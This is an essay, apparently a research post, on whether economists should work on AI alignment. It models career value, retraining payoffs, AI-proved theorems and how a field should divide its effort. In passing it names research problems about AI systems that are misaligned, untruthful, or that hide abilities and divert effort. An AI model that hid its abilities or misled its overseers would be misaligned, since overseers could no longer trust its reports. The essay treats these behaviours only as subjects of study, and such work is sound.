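The forum post *Alignment problems for economists* describes economists who are interested in alignment but see it as a risk to their careers. They don't understand the computer science, and they worry that economics journals won't publish the work. The post proposes a collection of problems that would suit an economics journal, need little knowledge of machine learning and take much longer to solve than to explain. One is to design rules that get a misaligned AI system to tell the truth. Another is to coordinate the many AI assistants in Christiano's amplification scheme.

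A reader objected that these requirements would tend to select problems with little impact. The post had already argued that even a small chance of a modest contribution would be worthwhile, since these economists would not otherwise work on alignment at all. In the model, however, they give up *b* + *sv* by leaving institutional work, so a modest contribution has to be worth more than that.

Leading economists, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, have since started working on the first problem on the list. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, they are also studying what an AI system should remember and forget, a choice that designers of human institutions do not have.

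Their example shows why a single value of *p* for all economists is too crude. An economist might have a *p* of 0.3 on designing rules for AI agents and almost zero on the inner workings of a neural network. The problem's importance also matters. If rules for AI agents are a fifth as valuable as the most important direct work, *v* falls from 100 to 20, and the economist's direct work is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. That is still more than the 3 from institutional work in the original example, but the gap is much smaller than it would be with a *v* of 100.

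Economists can also retrain. Suppose three years of study, during which an economist produces nothing, would raise *p* from 0.05 to 0.3 on the most important problems. Over ten years, the economist would produce 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 times *v*, compared with 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times *v* without the training. Training produces more value as long as the work can still help for more than about 3.6 years from the start of the training. On Ord's forecast this is very likely, and on Kokotajlo's it is more likely than not. The larger risk is that the training raises *p* by less than the economist hoped.

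### When AI can prove the theorems

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove. Much of the economics that might help with AI also consists of proving theorems, so the value of human work on it may be changing quickly.

Suppose a theorist spends 60 per cent of a project on proofs and the rest on choosing the question, setting the assumptions and checking them against real systems. If AI reduces the time spent on proofs to almost nothing, the theorist can finish two and a half times as many projects. But specialists in machine learning have the same tools, so *p* would not necessarily rise. It could fall for an economist whose main advantage was skill at proofs, and rise for one who is good at finding the right question but had depended on others for the mathematics.

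Many theorems that bear on AI alignment, such as those of Marklund and colleagues and of Bergemann and colleagues, have sound proofs, but their assumptions are in doubt. More theorems of this kind would not show how real AI agents behave, so researchers would still have to measure how much those agents divert effort, hide abilities or respond to a change in rewards.

AI therefore strengthens Ord's argument for delaying some work. If developers will not need a proof until 2030, a theorist who spends 2027 on it may be doing work that AI could do in an afternoon by 2030. Measurements can be harder to speed up. Faster analysis would not have shortened the Gujarat trial much, because factories and auditors needed time to respond. Experiments on AI agents are quicker, but waiting can still mean losing data, because researchers cannot later collect records that a company failed to keep. An economist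 who wants to work on AI now should probably favour experiments and records over proofs, unless the proof is needed to design an experiment.

Some people expect human theorists to remain valuable. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and the grant was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Good mathematicians may be unusually able to turn a vague worry about AI into a question that a proof could answer, but the grant is not yet evidence that they will be useful.

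### Why a field can divide its effort

A field should often support both kinds of work even when one is clearly more valuable on average, because the first few people in the smaller area can achieve more than the last few in the larger one. Suppose 100 researchers are equally good at everything. The *n* researchers who do direct work produce a benefit of 3√*n*, and the other *m*, who work on institutions, produce √*m*, counting the benefits now and for AI together. With everyone on direct work, the total is 3 × 10 = 30. With 90 on direct work and 10 on institutions, it is about 28.5 + 3.2 = 31.6, the highest possible total.

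The best division depends heavily on how much more valuable direct work is. If it is three times as valuable at equal size, as in this example, 600 researchers on direct work should have about 67 counterparts on institutions. If it is ten times as valuable, they should have only six. Shallow Review counted five to ten full-time researchers in the small area that includes the AI Objectives Institute and full-stack alignment. So the present division is roughly right if direct work's advantage is about tenfold, but the smaller area needs many more people if the advantage is only threefold.

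This reasoning applies only to work that connects institutions with AI, because ordinary institutional reform already has thousands of economists.

An individual is in a different position, because one person's work hardly changes the value of the next person's. If an economist's first month on AI is worth more than a month on hospital payments, the last month of the year will be too. Dividing time also means learning two subjects. If each takes two years to learn, someone with a ten-year career has eight productive years after learning one subject, but only six after learning both. The exception is a project that needs both kinds of knowledge, such as testing auditing rules on AI agents. It also makes sense to spend a few months trying each kind of work before choosing, since most people don't know their own *p*.

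When the field is divided in the best way between AI and institutions, another average researcher would add the same value to either side. Personal fit should then decide who works on which. Economists who are best at reform should stay with institutions, and those with a talent for AI should move. Ord likewise asks funders and career advisers to consider the whole community's mix of work, including projects that need more than five years. A funder can follow this advice by supporting 90 people on AI and 10 on institutions, without requiring any of them to split their time.
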